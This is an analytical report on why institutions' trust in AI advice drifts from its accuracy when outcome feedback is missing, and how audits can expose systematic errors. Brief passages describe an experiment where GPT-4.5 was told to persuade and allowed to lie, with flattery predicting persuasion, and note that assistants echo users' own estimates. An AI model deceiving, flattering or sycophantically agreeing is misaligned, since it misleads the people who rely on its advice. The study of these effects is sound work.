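# Trust in AI advice without outcome feedback, and the audits that find systematic errors

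## What outcome feedback is and why institutions often lack it

AI advice is a forecast, estimate, summary or recommendation from an AI system that a person or organisation may act on. A finance ministry might ask for the likely cost of a benefit reform, or an intelligence agency might ask whether a foreign government will last the year. Outcome feedback is later information about whether the advice was right, such as what the reform actually cost or whether the government fell. Many institutions that take AI advice get little outcome feedback, and some get none.

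Trust and reliance also need separate definitions, because people often confuse them. Trust is how reliable people believe the advice to be, and researchers usually measure it by asking them. Reliance is how far people act on the advice, and researchers observe it in behaviour. An official may say in a survey that she distrusts a system but still use its estimate in the budget to meet a deadline, while a colleague who thinks highly of the same system may rarely use it. To find out whether the advice is accurate, someone has to compare it with the outcome, because neither trust nor reliance shows this.

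### Official bodies that already use AI advice

In April 2026 Michael Ellis, deputy director of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), said in a speech that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no human took part in the writing, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing the news outlet Politico, uses the phrase "fully autonomous". Defense One's account contains only the weaker wording, so it remains unclear how much people did before and after the drafting.

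The plans probably matter more than the one report. Semafor reports that Ellis expects AI "co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. In the speech that Defense One covered, he said they will not "do the thinking" for analysts but will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, the agency's rules for sound analysis. Comparing drafts with those standards tests the reasoning and the prose before a report goes out, but it cannot show whether the event in question later happened. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, as saying that the agency cannot "wait for a risk-free approach", and also reports a promise to correct course along the way, which requires knowing which advice went wrong.

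Economic ministries are also moving toward using AI, though somewhat more cautiously. Russia's finance ministry plans to use AI models in its forecasts of federal revenue, according to Vedomosti's *Минфин планирует использовать ИИ для прогноза доходов госбюджета* (2026), a newspaper report on the ministry's budget guidelines for 2027 to 2029. ERR News' *Finance ministry to use artificial intelligence in its election promises analysis* reports that Estonia's finance ministry has estimated the cost of parties' election promises since 2007 and wants AI to help with this for the coming spring election. The Estonian tool would split party platforms into single promises, sort them by policy area and search old budgets and analyses for background. The ministry was still looking for a company to build it.

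Both ministries keep people in charge. Russia's finance minister says the specialist who makes the decision has the final say, and Estonian analysts will review and supplement everything the tool produces. Such review catches some errors, such as absurd figures that an experienced analyst will notice, but it can't replace outcome feedback. Apart from errors visible on the page, an analyst who approves five hundred plausible estimates and never learns how they turned out has no better grounds for judging the next one than she had at the start.

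### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Systematic error leans the same way across many cases, so it does not average out, whereas random error scatters in both directions. Suppose two AI systems each estimate the cost of four programmes, each of which ends up costing £100 million. System A's estimates are £90, £110, £95 and £105 million. System B's are £92, £94, £91 and £95 million.

B's estimates are slightly better for individual programmes, missing by £7 million on average compared with £7.5 million for A's. But A is better on the total, because its four errors cancel exactly while B's leave the ministry £28 million short. If the same pattern held over 100 such programmes, with spending of £10 billion and errors independent of one another, A's total would typically be around £80 million too high or too low, and B's would be about £700 million too low. As cases are added, random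 error shrinks as a proportion of the total, while systematic error stays at the same proportion.

Nobody handling these programmes one at a time would find B's fault. In any single case, a miss of 5 to 9 per cent looks like ordinary bad luck, and the official in charge can usually name a local reason for it, such as a late contractor or a wet winter. The systematic error appears only when someone compares many estimates with the final costs. To do that, the final costs must exist, someone must know them, and the estimates must still be on file.

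### Kind and wicked learning environments

In 2001 the psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" learning environments, where feedback is plentiful, accurate and tied to the judgement it concerns, from "wicked" ones, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (Didau, 2015) quotes his example of a kind environment, weather forecasting, in which the forecaster soon sees whether she was right. His example of a wicked environment is the emergency room, where a physician may know a great deal and still not learn what happened to the patient.

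Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early 20th-century New York physician who was famous for detecting typhoid at its earliest stage. He felt each patient's tongue with his fingers before making his forecast. His forecasts always came true because his hands carried the infection from patient to patient, so the prompt feedback he received wrongly confirmed his skill at diagnosis.

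Their paper explains the distinction by comparing the setting in which a person learns with the setting in which she applies what she has learned. An environment is kind when the two match, apart from random noise, and wicked when they differ systematically. Take a personnel manager who learns from past recruits how well a test predicts performance. If she hired only those who scored above 10, she has no evidence about the rest. If the recruits then received excellent mentors, their good performance makes the test look better than it is. And if the pool of applicants has changed without her noticing, her experience is with a different kind of applicant. An institution that uses AI advice can easily end up in this last position, since a supplier may replace the model while officials go on relying on the old model's record.

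Hogarth and colleagues point out that predictions may be worse in a kind environment with a lot of noise than in some wicked ones. More experience still helps in the kind environment because noise averages out over many cases, but it might not help at all in a wicked one if the new cases come from the same distorted sample.

Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the successes of experts such as fire commanders, expected to disagree about when to trust professional intuition. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions they agreed on. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues to what will happen, and the person must have had an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Experienced nurses who sense an infection in a newborn before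 the blood test shows it can meet both conditions. Long-range political forecasters fail the first. In Philip Tetlock's study of their predictions, highly educated experts did no better over the long term than untrained newspaper readers. In both cases, the expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is right.

The two conditions concern human intuition, but they also apply fairly directly to AI advice. Anyone who works with an AI system develops an intuition about when to believe it. That intuition can become accurate only if the system's errors follow a recognisable pattern and the user sees those errors.

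Advice can still be good where users cannot learn from outcomes. Kahneman and Klein cite a meta-analysis of 136 comparisons between clinicians' judgements and mechanical rules, mostly in psychology and medicine. The rules did better in 63, the clinicians in 8, and 65 showed no difference. In noisy settings a formula picks up weak regularities and applies them consistently, which people find hard. So an AI system may well deserve more reliance than the official who uses it, even on questions where the official's instincts are worthless. But researchers could make these comparisons only because somebody had recorded what happened to the patients and students, and without such records it is hard to distinguish a superior system from an inferior but persuasive one.

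Outcome feedback makes learning possible, but it does not guarantee that anyone will change their mind. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training, and the training school's statistics indicated that the assessments had almost no predictive value. After learning this, he was still just as convinced that he understood each candidate.

### Five ways in which feedback goes missing

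Sometimes the outcome comes too late. A budget that runs to 2029, as the Russian guidelines do, rests on revenue figures that nobody can fully check before 2030. By then the ministry may have changed its model more than once, and the officials who chose it may have moved on. Officials can soon check forecasts for the coming quarter, but this feedback can mislead as well as help. Kahneman and Klein describe finance professionals and intelligence analysts who receive ample feedback on short-term work, while feedback on their long-term judgements is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". The confidence they gain from the short-term work carries over to the long-term judgements. A department that sees its AI system forecast next month's cash flow well could likewise place too much trust in the system's ten-year projections.

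In other cases the decision itself prevents the institution from observing the outcome. If a ministry rejects every programme that an AI system rates as risky, it sees results only for the programmes it approved and never learns how many of the others would have stayed within budget. The personnel manager has the same problem with the candidates she turned away. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, or selective outcomes. Elections have a similar effect on the Estonian exercise. Most promises made by parties that stay out of government will not become law, so the estimates of what they would have cost can't be checked against actual spending.

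A decision can also change the outcome. Suppose an AI forecast gives a hospital-building scheme a high probability of overspending, the ministry sends in cost controllers, and the scheme finishes on budget. The forecast may have been wrong, or it may have been right and prompted the action that prevented the overspending. The final accounts would be the same in both cases. With the typhoid physician, acting on the prediction caused the event instead of preventing it. Because the institution does receive an outcome in such cases, the problem is easier to overlook than a missing outcome.

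Some advice is too vague to check against outcomes. An AI-drafted briefing might warn that a neighbouring government "could face growing pressure over food prices in the medium term". That warning gives no date, probability or event that a later reader could look up, so it would fit both riots in the capital and a fairly quiet year. The briefing could instead give a 30% probability of food riots in the capital before the end of next June, which a clerk could check against the news on 1 July. Vague wording is usually defended as honest about uncertainty, and sometimes it is, but the explicit probability is just as honest. Drafting tools that produce hundreds of key judgments will widen or narrow this gap in feedback depending on which style their users ask for.

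The simplest reason institutions lack outcome feedback is that nobody recorded the advice. The UK Ministry of Defence does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the tools generate, according to a Freedom of Information request reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026). The US Department of Veterans Affairs also had no way to identify clinical records that staff had created with AI, according to FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*. Institutions cannot fix this later. The outcome of a 2026 forecast may be known in 2030, but it can't be used as feedback if the forecast has been lost or survives only as a sentence in a memo that nobody can trace to a system.

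### A ministry with 200 forecasts

A hypothetical example can illustrate an audit with numbers. A spending ministry receives 200 AI forecasts a year, each giving the probability that a particular programme will exceed its budget by more than 10%. The system puts that probability at 20% for 100 of the programmes and at 40% for the other 100.

If the probabilities are sound, roughly 20 programmes in the first group and 40 in the second should overspend by that margin. No single programme can confirm or refute this, since a 20% forecast is consistent with either outcome. The results from a single desk in the ministry are hardly more informative. An official who looks after ten of the programmes rated at 20% expects about two overruns. If the system is badly wrong and the true risk for each programme is 40%, she still has about a one-in-six chance of seeing two overruns or fewer, assuming the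 programmes succeed or fail independently. She would then conclude that the system is accurate or even too cautious. The ministry as a whole has far more evidence, provided that somebody collects the results from every desk.

These forecasts are specific, since each names an event, a threshold and a probability. But the ministry must still decide whether "budget" means the sum it first approved or the latest revision, because a programme whose budget is raised every spring might never exceed the latest figure by 10%. It must also record each forecast with its date and the version of the system that produced it. Even then, the final cost of some programmes won't be known for years, and officials who see a 40% forecast may turn the programme down or watch it more closely than others.

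## How people treat AI advice when nobody tells them whether it was right

In the strongest recent experiment, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people relied heavily on an AI adviser from the first conversation. If nobody told them the right answers, they kept relying on it even when it was wrong every time. These results do not support the natural expectation that trust grows when nobody checks the advice, so that a ministry would rely on an AI system more after a year without noticing a failure than it did in the first month.

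### Advisers that were always right, half right or always wrong

Each participant first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, choosing between two answers and stating a confidence from 0 to 100%. One question was whether a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half of its ten-day size on day 5 or day 9 (the answer is day 9). Students who tried the questions in advance got 47% right, which is no better than guessing.

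Each participant then discussed five of these questions with GPT-4.5, OpenAI's language model, in text chats of up to five minutes each. Jones and colleagues told the model which answer to defend, instructed it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to state falsehoods. Participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" who might not always be correct.

The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. It defended the correct answer in all four for one group of participants, in two for another and in none for the rest. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's own answer. In the first two experiments, it was right in that conversation about half the time, regardless of its track record. The main measure was how many participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

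In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students saw the correct answer after every conversation. On the final question, 95% of those with the always-right adviser switched to its answer, compared with 80% for the half-right adviser and 61% for the always-wrong one. The difference between 95% and 61% is statistically significant, but neither group differs significantly from the half-right group. The final question was the one each student had felt least sure about, so the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Feedback therefore helped, but most students still switched to the always-wrong adviser's answer after seeing it get all four earlier questions wrong.

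Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. This time 90%, 88% and 89% switched, and the adviser's record had no detectable effect.

The two groups of students had taken part at different times, so something other than feedback might have caused the difference between them. Experiment 3 therefore assigned 420 students at random to receive feedback or not. It also made persuasion harder by ending with the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average) and having the adviser always defend the wrong answer. Among students who had full conversations and received feedback, 67% gave in to the adviser with a perfect record and 21% to the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

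| Share who switched to the adviser's answer | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, without feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, with feedback | 67% | not included | 21% |
| Experiment 3, without feedback | 38% | not included | 48% |

These students had correctly learned from feedback that the adviser was reliable, and the first time it was wrong, 67% of them abandoned a right answer they had been almost certain of. Feedback on past advice helps people tell a good adviser from a bad one, but it doesn't help them spot the good adviser's next mistake.

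Some students in Experiment 3 saw only a line naming one answer as correct, instead of having a conversation. Far fewer of them switched (17%, against 42% of those who talked to the adviser), but feedback seemed to have much the same effect. With feedback, 25% followed the line when its source had always been right and 6% when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. So the problem probably extends beyond conversational assistants. A forecasting system that gives only a number may persuade fewer people, but without outcomes they would be no better at judging whether it was reliable.

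### Reliance that starts high and stays there

In Experiment 2, the students' reliance did not change systematically over the first four conversations, whichever adviser they had, but in Experiment 1 it changed with the evidence. When the adviser and student disagreed, the always-right adviser's success rate rose from 80% to 95%, while the always-wrong adviser's fell from 56% to 35%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high "and is lost rather than gained". This evidence suggests that the danger of missing feedback is that nothing reduces people's reliance on the adviser.

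Experiment 4 compared how adults recruited online responded to advice from GPT-5 and from other participants. All the decision-makers received feedback. In the first conversation where the decision-maker and adviser disagreed, 83% of people followed the AI's advice and 50% followed the human's. After four correct answers, 90% followed the AI's advice, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

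That comparison slightly understates the effect a good record can have, because most of the first conversations involved true answers, which are easier to defend, while only half of the final ones did. A fairer comparison, which the researchers added afterwards, shows a rise from 74% to 90%. The rise just reaches statistical significance, but in another version of the check it does not. Visible success may well increase reliance somewhat, but these people could see the success, so the result doesn't support the idea that reliance grows when outcomes stay hidden.

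Among the students in Experiment 3 who had the always-right adviser and no feedback, agreement rose from 65% to 100% over the opening conversations, which looks like growing trust, but it then fell to 38% on the final question. It is hard to conclude much from either the 100% or the 38%, because the first comes from only 18 conversations and the second from the question each student knew best.

Students' ratings of the adviser did not match how often they followed it. After Experiment 2, students rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how often the adviser had been wrong. Those with the always-right adviser gave an average of 3.0, and both other groups averaged 4.0. They had evidently noticed something about the adviser's quality, yet they followed good and bad advisers equally often. In Experiment 1, students rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, and 61% still followed its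 advice.

A second finding may explain the students' partial awareness, though Jones and colleagues label it exploratory because they had not planned the analysis in advance. In the first conversation, before the adviser had any record, true claims persuaded more people than false ones, by 88% to 54% in Experiment 2 and by 84% to 57% in the first two experiments combined. This gap did not reappear among the students without feedback in Experiment 3, where the figures were 65% and 59%. Data from all four experiments suggest that the advantage of truth depends on how sure people are to begin with. A true claim was about 1 percentage point more persuasive than a false one for someone 50% confident in her answer, and about 17 points more persuasive for someone 90% confident.

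So people can resist some falsehoods on subjects they think they know, yet still trust the adviser that gave them. Students without feedback rejected more of the always-wrong adviser's claims in the opening conversations, then followed it as readily as the others did on the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. An analyst might likewise reject a silly figure about her own field, then accept the same system's figure about a field she knows less well.

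These percentages may not apply to a government department. Everyone in the experiments without feedback was a student at one American university and had five short conversations in a single sitting. No money depended on their answers. GPT-4.5 was instructed to persuade them, while a ministry's forecasting system is normally meant to be accurate. An official may also use the same system for months, and field studies of trust over time are better suited to examining that. The students also worked as individuals, without the second reader or the file of past estimates that an institution can provide.

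The comparison between groups is more reliable than the percentages. The model had the same instructions to persuade in every group, and only the adviser's record and the feedback differed. Experiment 3 assigned both at random and found the same pattern as the first two experiments, on questions where the students were much harder to persuade.

### Judging an adviser without knowing the answers

Older studies had led Jones and colleagues to expect the opposite result. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, studied how advisers acquire reputations and how people discount advice in favour of their own opinion. Participants guessed the years of historical events, such as the signing of the US constitution, and received advice as a best guess with a range around it. Even without feedback, they could partly tell good advisers from poor ones.

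Jones and colleagues describe three kinds of clue that might explain this. A range from 1100 to 2020 shows that the adviser has no idea. A guess of 1450 for the date of the US constitution shows that the adviser knows very little history. A close guess, such as 1778, may jog the participant's memory, so that she recognises it as nearly right.

Wrong answers are much harder to spot when a question has only two possible answers. In the sourdough question, day 5 and day 9 are both listed as options, so the wrong one looks as plausible as the right one. GPT-4.5 could also surround a weak answer with a fluent explanation, which a bare date does not have. Institutions receive both kinds of AI advice. An estimate that a small grant scheme will cost £40 billion is obviously wrong, but a wrong forecast that a programme will overspend, with two paragraphs of reasons, is not.

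Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested a more general way of learning about an adviser without feedback. People may roughly track how often the adviser agrees with them, giving more weight to cases where they feel confident. An adviser who contradicts someone when she is certain then loses more of her trust than one who contradicts her when she is guessing. Their participants distinguished better from worse advisers in this way.

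An official can tell which adviser is better by counting how often each agrees with her, even if she never learns the right answers. Suppose she is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and her errors are independent of her advisers' errors. An adviser who is right 90% of the time will agree with her on 74% of questions, because both are right on 72% and both are wrong on 2%. An adviser who is right 60% of the time will agree with her on 56%.

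In general, if the official is right with probability p and an independent adviser is right with probability a, they agree with probability pa + (1 − p)(1 − a). This rises with the adviser's accuracy only if p is above one half. If the official is right exactly half the time, she will agree with every independent adviser on 50% of questions, however accurate the adviser is. If she is right less often, she will agree less with better advisers, so they will seem worse to her.

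Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues could not judge the adviser's accuracy by counting how often it agreed with them. Each student had confidently answered two of the four opening questions correctly and two incorrectly, and the adviser agreed with the student on two and disagreed on two, however accurate it was. This probably explains a good part of the difference from Pescetelli and Yeung's result. The students' failure therefore shows that people cannot judge an AI system without feedback when their own knowledge doesn't help them assess it, but not that they can never do so.

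It is less clear how often real users are in that position. The students were wrong in 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, which would make confidence a poor guide. But the researchers had picked questions that people find difficult, and an experienced budget analyst may be right about most of the things she feels sure of. However, people tend to consult AI systems about things they are unsure of, where they have little knowledge to compare the advice with.

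### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

People use agreement to judge machines as well as other people. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, ran three randomised experiments on how people decide whether to rely on a machine learning model when they have little or no information about its performance. Their reliance depended on how often the model agreed with them on the cases they felt confident about. The strength of this effect also depended on how confident they were in the cases where they and the model disagreed, and the effect changed once they received figures on the model's overall performance.

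Only a few studies have looked at reliance on AI when performance feedback is scarce, according to *To Err Is AI!* (2024), a later paper on helping people rely on AI appropriately. A thesis chapter, *Psychology of advisor choice*, extended the idea by letting participants get to know two human-style advisers and then choose which one to consult. In one of its two tasks, a visual judgement about dots, no participants received feedback while learning about the advisers. An institution choosing between two suppliers' systems after a trial period may be in much the same situation if the outcomes are not yet known.

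The arithmetic above assumed that the official's errors were independent of the adviser's. When both make the same errors, agreement is misleading. Suppose again that she is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and that a second system is right on exactly the same 80%. It agrees with her every time, while the independent adviser with 90% accuracy agrees with her on only 74% of questions. If she goes by agreement, she will choose the less accurate of the two, and it will repeat her mistakes on the questions where she most needs a different answer.

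Numerical estimates have the same problem. In the earlier example of four £100 million programmes, System A's estimates ran from £90 million to £110 million with errors that cancelled out, while System B's ran from £91 million to £95 million and were all too low. Suppose an official is also too optimistic and privately expects each programme to cost £93 million. System B's estimates are always within £2 million of her own figure, while one of System A's is £17 million away. Without the final costs, she would reasonably judge B to be steady and A to be erratic, and seeing estimates for another hundred programmes would strengthen that opinion.

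Officials and models can easily acquire the same errors. A model trained on a department's optimistic past estimates will tend to produce optimistic estimates too, and so will an official who trained on the same files. If both leave out the same category of cost, comparing their figures will not reveal the omission.

A chat assistant can also agree with users by following their lead. If an official includes her own estimate in her question, an answer close to it gives her little independent support. Jones and colleagues list agreeableness among the features of AI assistants that could build trust unrelated to accuracy. In the conversations they studied, flattery in the adviser's first message was the only tactic they examined that predicted persuasion after they controlled for how the participant opened the chat. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the persuasion.

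### When the advice gets worse halfway through

Institutions may also face a system that starts well and then deteriorates, for example after a supplier's update. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, simulated such a decline at Paderborn University in Germany. Their 131 participants, some in a laboratory and some online, sorted 216 images into two categories. Some sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out from examples, and others separated real photographs from AI-generated ones. Everyone first did the task alone, then repeated it at least a day later with advice that supposedly came from an AI system.

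The researchers had created the advice themselves. It was right about 90% of the time in the first three blocks of trials, then about 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three, and finally 90% again. Participants rated their trust and distrust on a seven-point scale five times during the experiment. Peters and Scharlau mention feedback on the answers only for practice rounds.

The paper contradicts itself about what happened to trust. The abstract states that trust rose and distrust fell after the advice got worse, but the results section and the conclusion state the reverse. The printed regression coefficients comparing ratings at the end of the bad period with earlier ratings are +0.17 for trust and −0.14 for distrust. If higher numbers mean more trust, these signs fit the abstract, but the text beside them describes a fall in trust. Until the contradiction is resolved, this experiment can't be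 cited as evidence that trust either rises or falls when advice gets worse.

The behavioural results are easier to interpret. Peters and Scharlau measured performance with d′, which is zero when someone cannot tell the two categories apart and rises as they get better at it. Participants averaged 0.95 when they worked alone and about 2.0 with good advice. Their average fell to between 1.3 and 1.4 when the advice turned bad, and went back to 2.0 when the good advice returned. The researchers take this to mean that participants used the advice in much the same way after the period of bad advice as before it.

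Overall, participants accepted 86% of the correct advice but also 45% of the incorrect advice. They were clearly using their own judgement to filter it, which fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that people can resist some false claims. The experiment had no comparison group that received feedback throughout, so it cannot show how much better people would have done with feedback.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

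These experiments all measure which answer people give, but AI advice can also affect whether they answer at all. An official who would otherwise have reported that nobody knows a figure may now put one in the budget. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this effect, with 3,132 participants in total. Each participant was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

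The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would be likely to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. They wanted bad advice because following good advice would have been sensible, and a fall in "I don't know" answers would then have been no cause for concern.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. Some requests to the model had failed for technical reasons, so the second experiment used saved wrong answers and found a larger gap. In the next three, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it.

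| Share of questions on which people withheld an answer | No money at stake, without AI | No money at stake, with AI | Money at stake, without AI | Money at stake, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a (314 people) | 36% | 6% | not tested | not tested |
| Study 1b (310 people) | 44% | 3% | not tested | not tested |
| Study 2 (812 people) | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Study 3 (843 people) | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
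| Study 4 (853 people, AI answer always shown) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

The extra answers were mostly wrong. When no money was at stake, people without AI answered correctly 27.5% of the time, compared with 9.2% for people with AI. If people with AI had only replaced blanks with wrong answers, their share of correct answers would have stayed the same. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that some people must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

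Confidence, by contrast, was higher with AI. Participants in Study 2 rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question, and among those with no money at stake the average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. A small part of that difference may come from people who declined to answer and reported low confidence. But even if all of them had reported zero, average confidence in the remaining answers without AI would have been only about 36.

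Paying people for accuracy made them more careful. In Study 2, it reduced the number of questions on which they consulted the AI from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six, and raised their share of correct answers with AI from 10% to 17%. Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile only if a person was more than 50% likely to be right. With AI available, people got 17% of the questions right and declined to answer 2%, so they lost an average of about 6 cents per question, compared with a little over 1 cent without AI. The incentive was small, and Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether a larger sum or a threat to someone's reputation would have a larger effect.

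None of the five experiments compared people who learned the correct answers with people who did not, so they cannot show whether feedback would have restored the willingness to say "I don't know". They also all used one kind of question and an adviser that was nearly always wrong, which an institution would presumably not keep if it knew. With a system that is usually right, people should answer more often than they would alone, but the experiments did not test whether they would still hold back on questions where the system is likely to fail.

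## How use and confidence can raise each other inside an institution

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who never learned the right answers relied on their adviser about as heavily at the end as at the start. But each student worked alone, while officials in a ministry see which tools their colleagues use. Managers also count the users, and a system that nobody complains about tends to get more work. An institution's confidence in AI advice could therefore grow even if no individual's trust does.

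Suppose a budget unit starts using an AI system to estimate programme costs. Officials act on the estimates but find few errors, because final costs arrive years later or nobody compares them with the estimates. Managers take the lack of complaints as a sign that the system works and extend it to more programmes. Analysts then make fewer estimates of their own, which were the unit's main way of noticing the system's errors. The unit finds even fewer errors, so the system's record looks better at the next review and managers have more reason to extend it again.

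Some of these steps have much better evidence than others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Officials act on the advice | Direct, from experiments and field studies, including cases where the advice was wrong |
| Few errors come to light | Direct in experiments, where people accept many wrong answers; institutions rarely measure it |
| People read silence as success | Indirect, from interviews and from research on other kinds of decision |
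| Use widens | Direct, but no study has shown that silence is the cause |
| Independent work shrinks | Slight, mainly from software developers |
| Even fewer errors come to light | Inference from the step before |

No field study of AI advice seems to have followed one institution through all six steps, so the loop as a whole is still a hypothesis.

### Counting silence as success

An invented example shows how far confidence could drift from accuracy. A unit starts out expecting the system to be right 60% of the time, and holds this view about as firmly as if it had seen 6 right answers and 4 wrong ones. It then receives 100 pieces of advice, of which 30 are wrong, but the unit learns of only 3 of the errors.

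If the unit counts the other 97 as correct, it has now counted 103 right answers out of 110 and believes the system is 94% accurate. If all 30 errors had surfaced, it would have counted 76 out of 110, or 69%, close to the true figure of 70%.

Receiving more advice doesn't solve the problem. If a share e of the advice is wrong and a share d of the errors comes to light, a unit that counts advice as correct unless it learns of an error will eventually estimate accuracy at 1 − ed. Here e is 0.3 and d is 0.1, so the estimate is 97%. The unit would reach the same figure if the system made errors only 3% of the time and staff caught all of them.

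Now suppose a supplier's update makes the system worse, so that 50 of the next 100 pieces of advice are wrong. The analysts have moved on to other work and notice only 2 of these errors. The unit adds 98 apparent successes to its record, bringing it to 201 out of 210. The unit's estimate of the system's accuracy has risen from 94% to 96%, while the actual accuracy has fallen from 70% to 50%.

The unit would have done much better to check a few randomly chosen cases thoroughly. Suppose it had checked 10 of the first 100 pieces of advice this way and found 3 wrong. It would have known of the same number of errors, but out of 10 cases instead of 100. Adding 7 right and 3 wrong answers to its initial belief gives 13 out of 20, or 65%. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, and another random ten might have contained one error or five, but the result would not be biased in the system's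 favour.

The example is extreme, since few officials would treat the absence of known errors as full proof of success. It is still some evidence of accuracy if errors would usually come to light. When only a tenth of them do, a perfect system would produce no known errors in 100 cases and the system in the example would produce about three, a small difference that a busy office could easily miss.

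### Why experience can increase confidence without skill

Psychologists studied the same problem in human judgement long before people used language models for forecasts. In *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth examined why people remain confident in their judgement when research keeps finding it poor, in some clinical settings no better than chance.

Their explanation is that people mostly see what happens to the cases they accept, and they judge themselves by how many of those succeed. That success rate depends on skill, but also on how common success is and how many cases they accept. Suppose 80 out of 100 programmes would stay within budget whoever chose them. An AI system that cannot tell them apart recommends 50, the ministry funds those, and about 40 stay within budget, so officials see a success rate of 80%. About 40 of the other 50 would have stayed within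 budget too, which would have shown officials that the system had no skill, but the ministry never ran those programmes.

Experience makes this worse because successes accumulate. After ten such rounds, the ministry can point to about 400 programmes the system recommended that stayed within budget. Einhorn and Hogarth also argued that people tend to look for cases that confirm a judgement and neglect those that could refute it, so officials are unlikely to look for the rejected programmes.

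*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) applies similar reasoning to whole organisations. It describes "superstitious learning", in which people feel strongly that they have learned something but are mistaken about which actions led to which outcomes. This happens easily in good times, when almost any routine seems to work. A ministry that introduces an AI system just as construction prices fall may see most of its building projects finish under budget and credit the system.

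Levitt and March also described the "competency trap", in which an organisation gets acceptable results from an inferior procedure, so it keeps using that procedure and improves at it. It gains too little experience with a better procedure to find out that it is better. With AI advice, analysts who rarely make their own estimates will probably become slower and less accurate at making them. If the unit later compares the analysts with the system, the system may perform better because the analysts are out of practice. Managers would then have a sound reason to use the system more, even though it has not improved.

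Maurizio Zollo tested for superstitious learning in US bank mergers in *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* (2009). Mergers, like major policy decisions, are rare, and their results are hard to assess objectively. Zollo found that the higher managers rated the success of their previous acquisitions, the worse their current merger performed. This relationship became stronger as managers gained experience, and was weaker where the bank had systematically written down what it learned.

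The managers in that study used their own judgement, not AI advice, and a correlation among mergers can't establish that overconfidence caused the poor results. Still, the study is the nearest thing to field evidence that people read success into unclear outcomes and that experience doesn't stop them from doing so. The finding about written knowledge is encouraging for anyone planning an audit, because a ministry can keep records of AI advice even when it can't yet score the advice.

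### When departments copy each other

Confidence can also spread between departments that each behave sensibly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how people who learn from each other's choices can all make the same mistake. A cascade begins when earlier people's choices outweigh what the next person knows privately. From then on, everyone makes the same choice, and their choices give later people no new information.

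Suppose 21 departments decide in turn whether to adopt an AI forecasting system that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each runs a small trial that is right 70% of the time. Each department can see which earlier departments adopted the system, but not their trial results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own trial.

The first department's trial goes well, so it adopts the system, and the same happens in the second. The third department's trial goes badly, but it infers from the first two adoptions that both earlier trials went well. Two good trials and one bad one leave a 70% chance that the system is good, so the third department adopts it too. The fourth is in the same position, because it knows that the third would have adopted the system whatever the result of its own trial. The last department sees 20 adopters, but their choices reflect the evidence of only two trials.

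If the system is bad, the first two trials have a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) of both giving the wrong result and a 49% chance of both giving the right one. Otherwise the trials disagree, their evidence cancels out, and the next two departments start afresh. The departments therefore end up in a cascade of adoption with probability 9/(9 + 49), or about 16%. If they had all shared their trial results and followed the majority, they would have adopted the bad system less than 3% of the time.

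Real departments talk to each other, so they may share more than this. Some adopt a system only because a central office has bought it for everyone, so their use is no evidence of its quality. In either case, a later department that treats all 20 adopters as independent judges will be far too confident.

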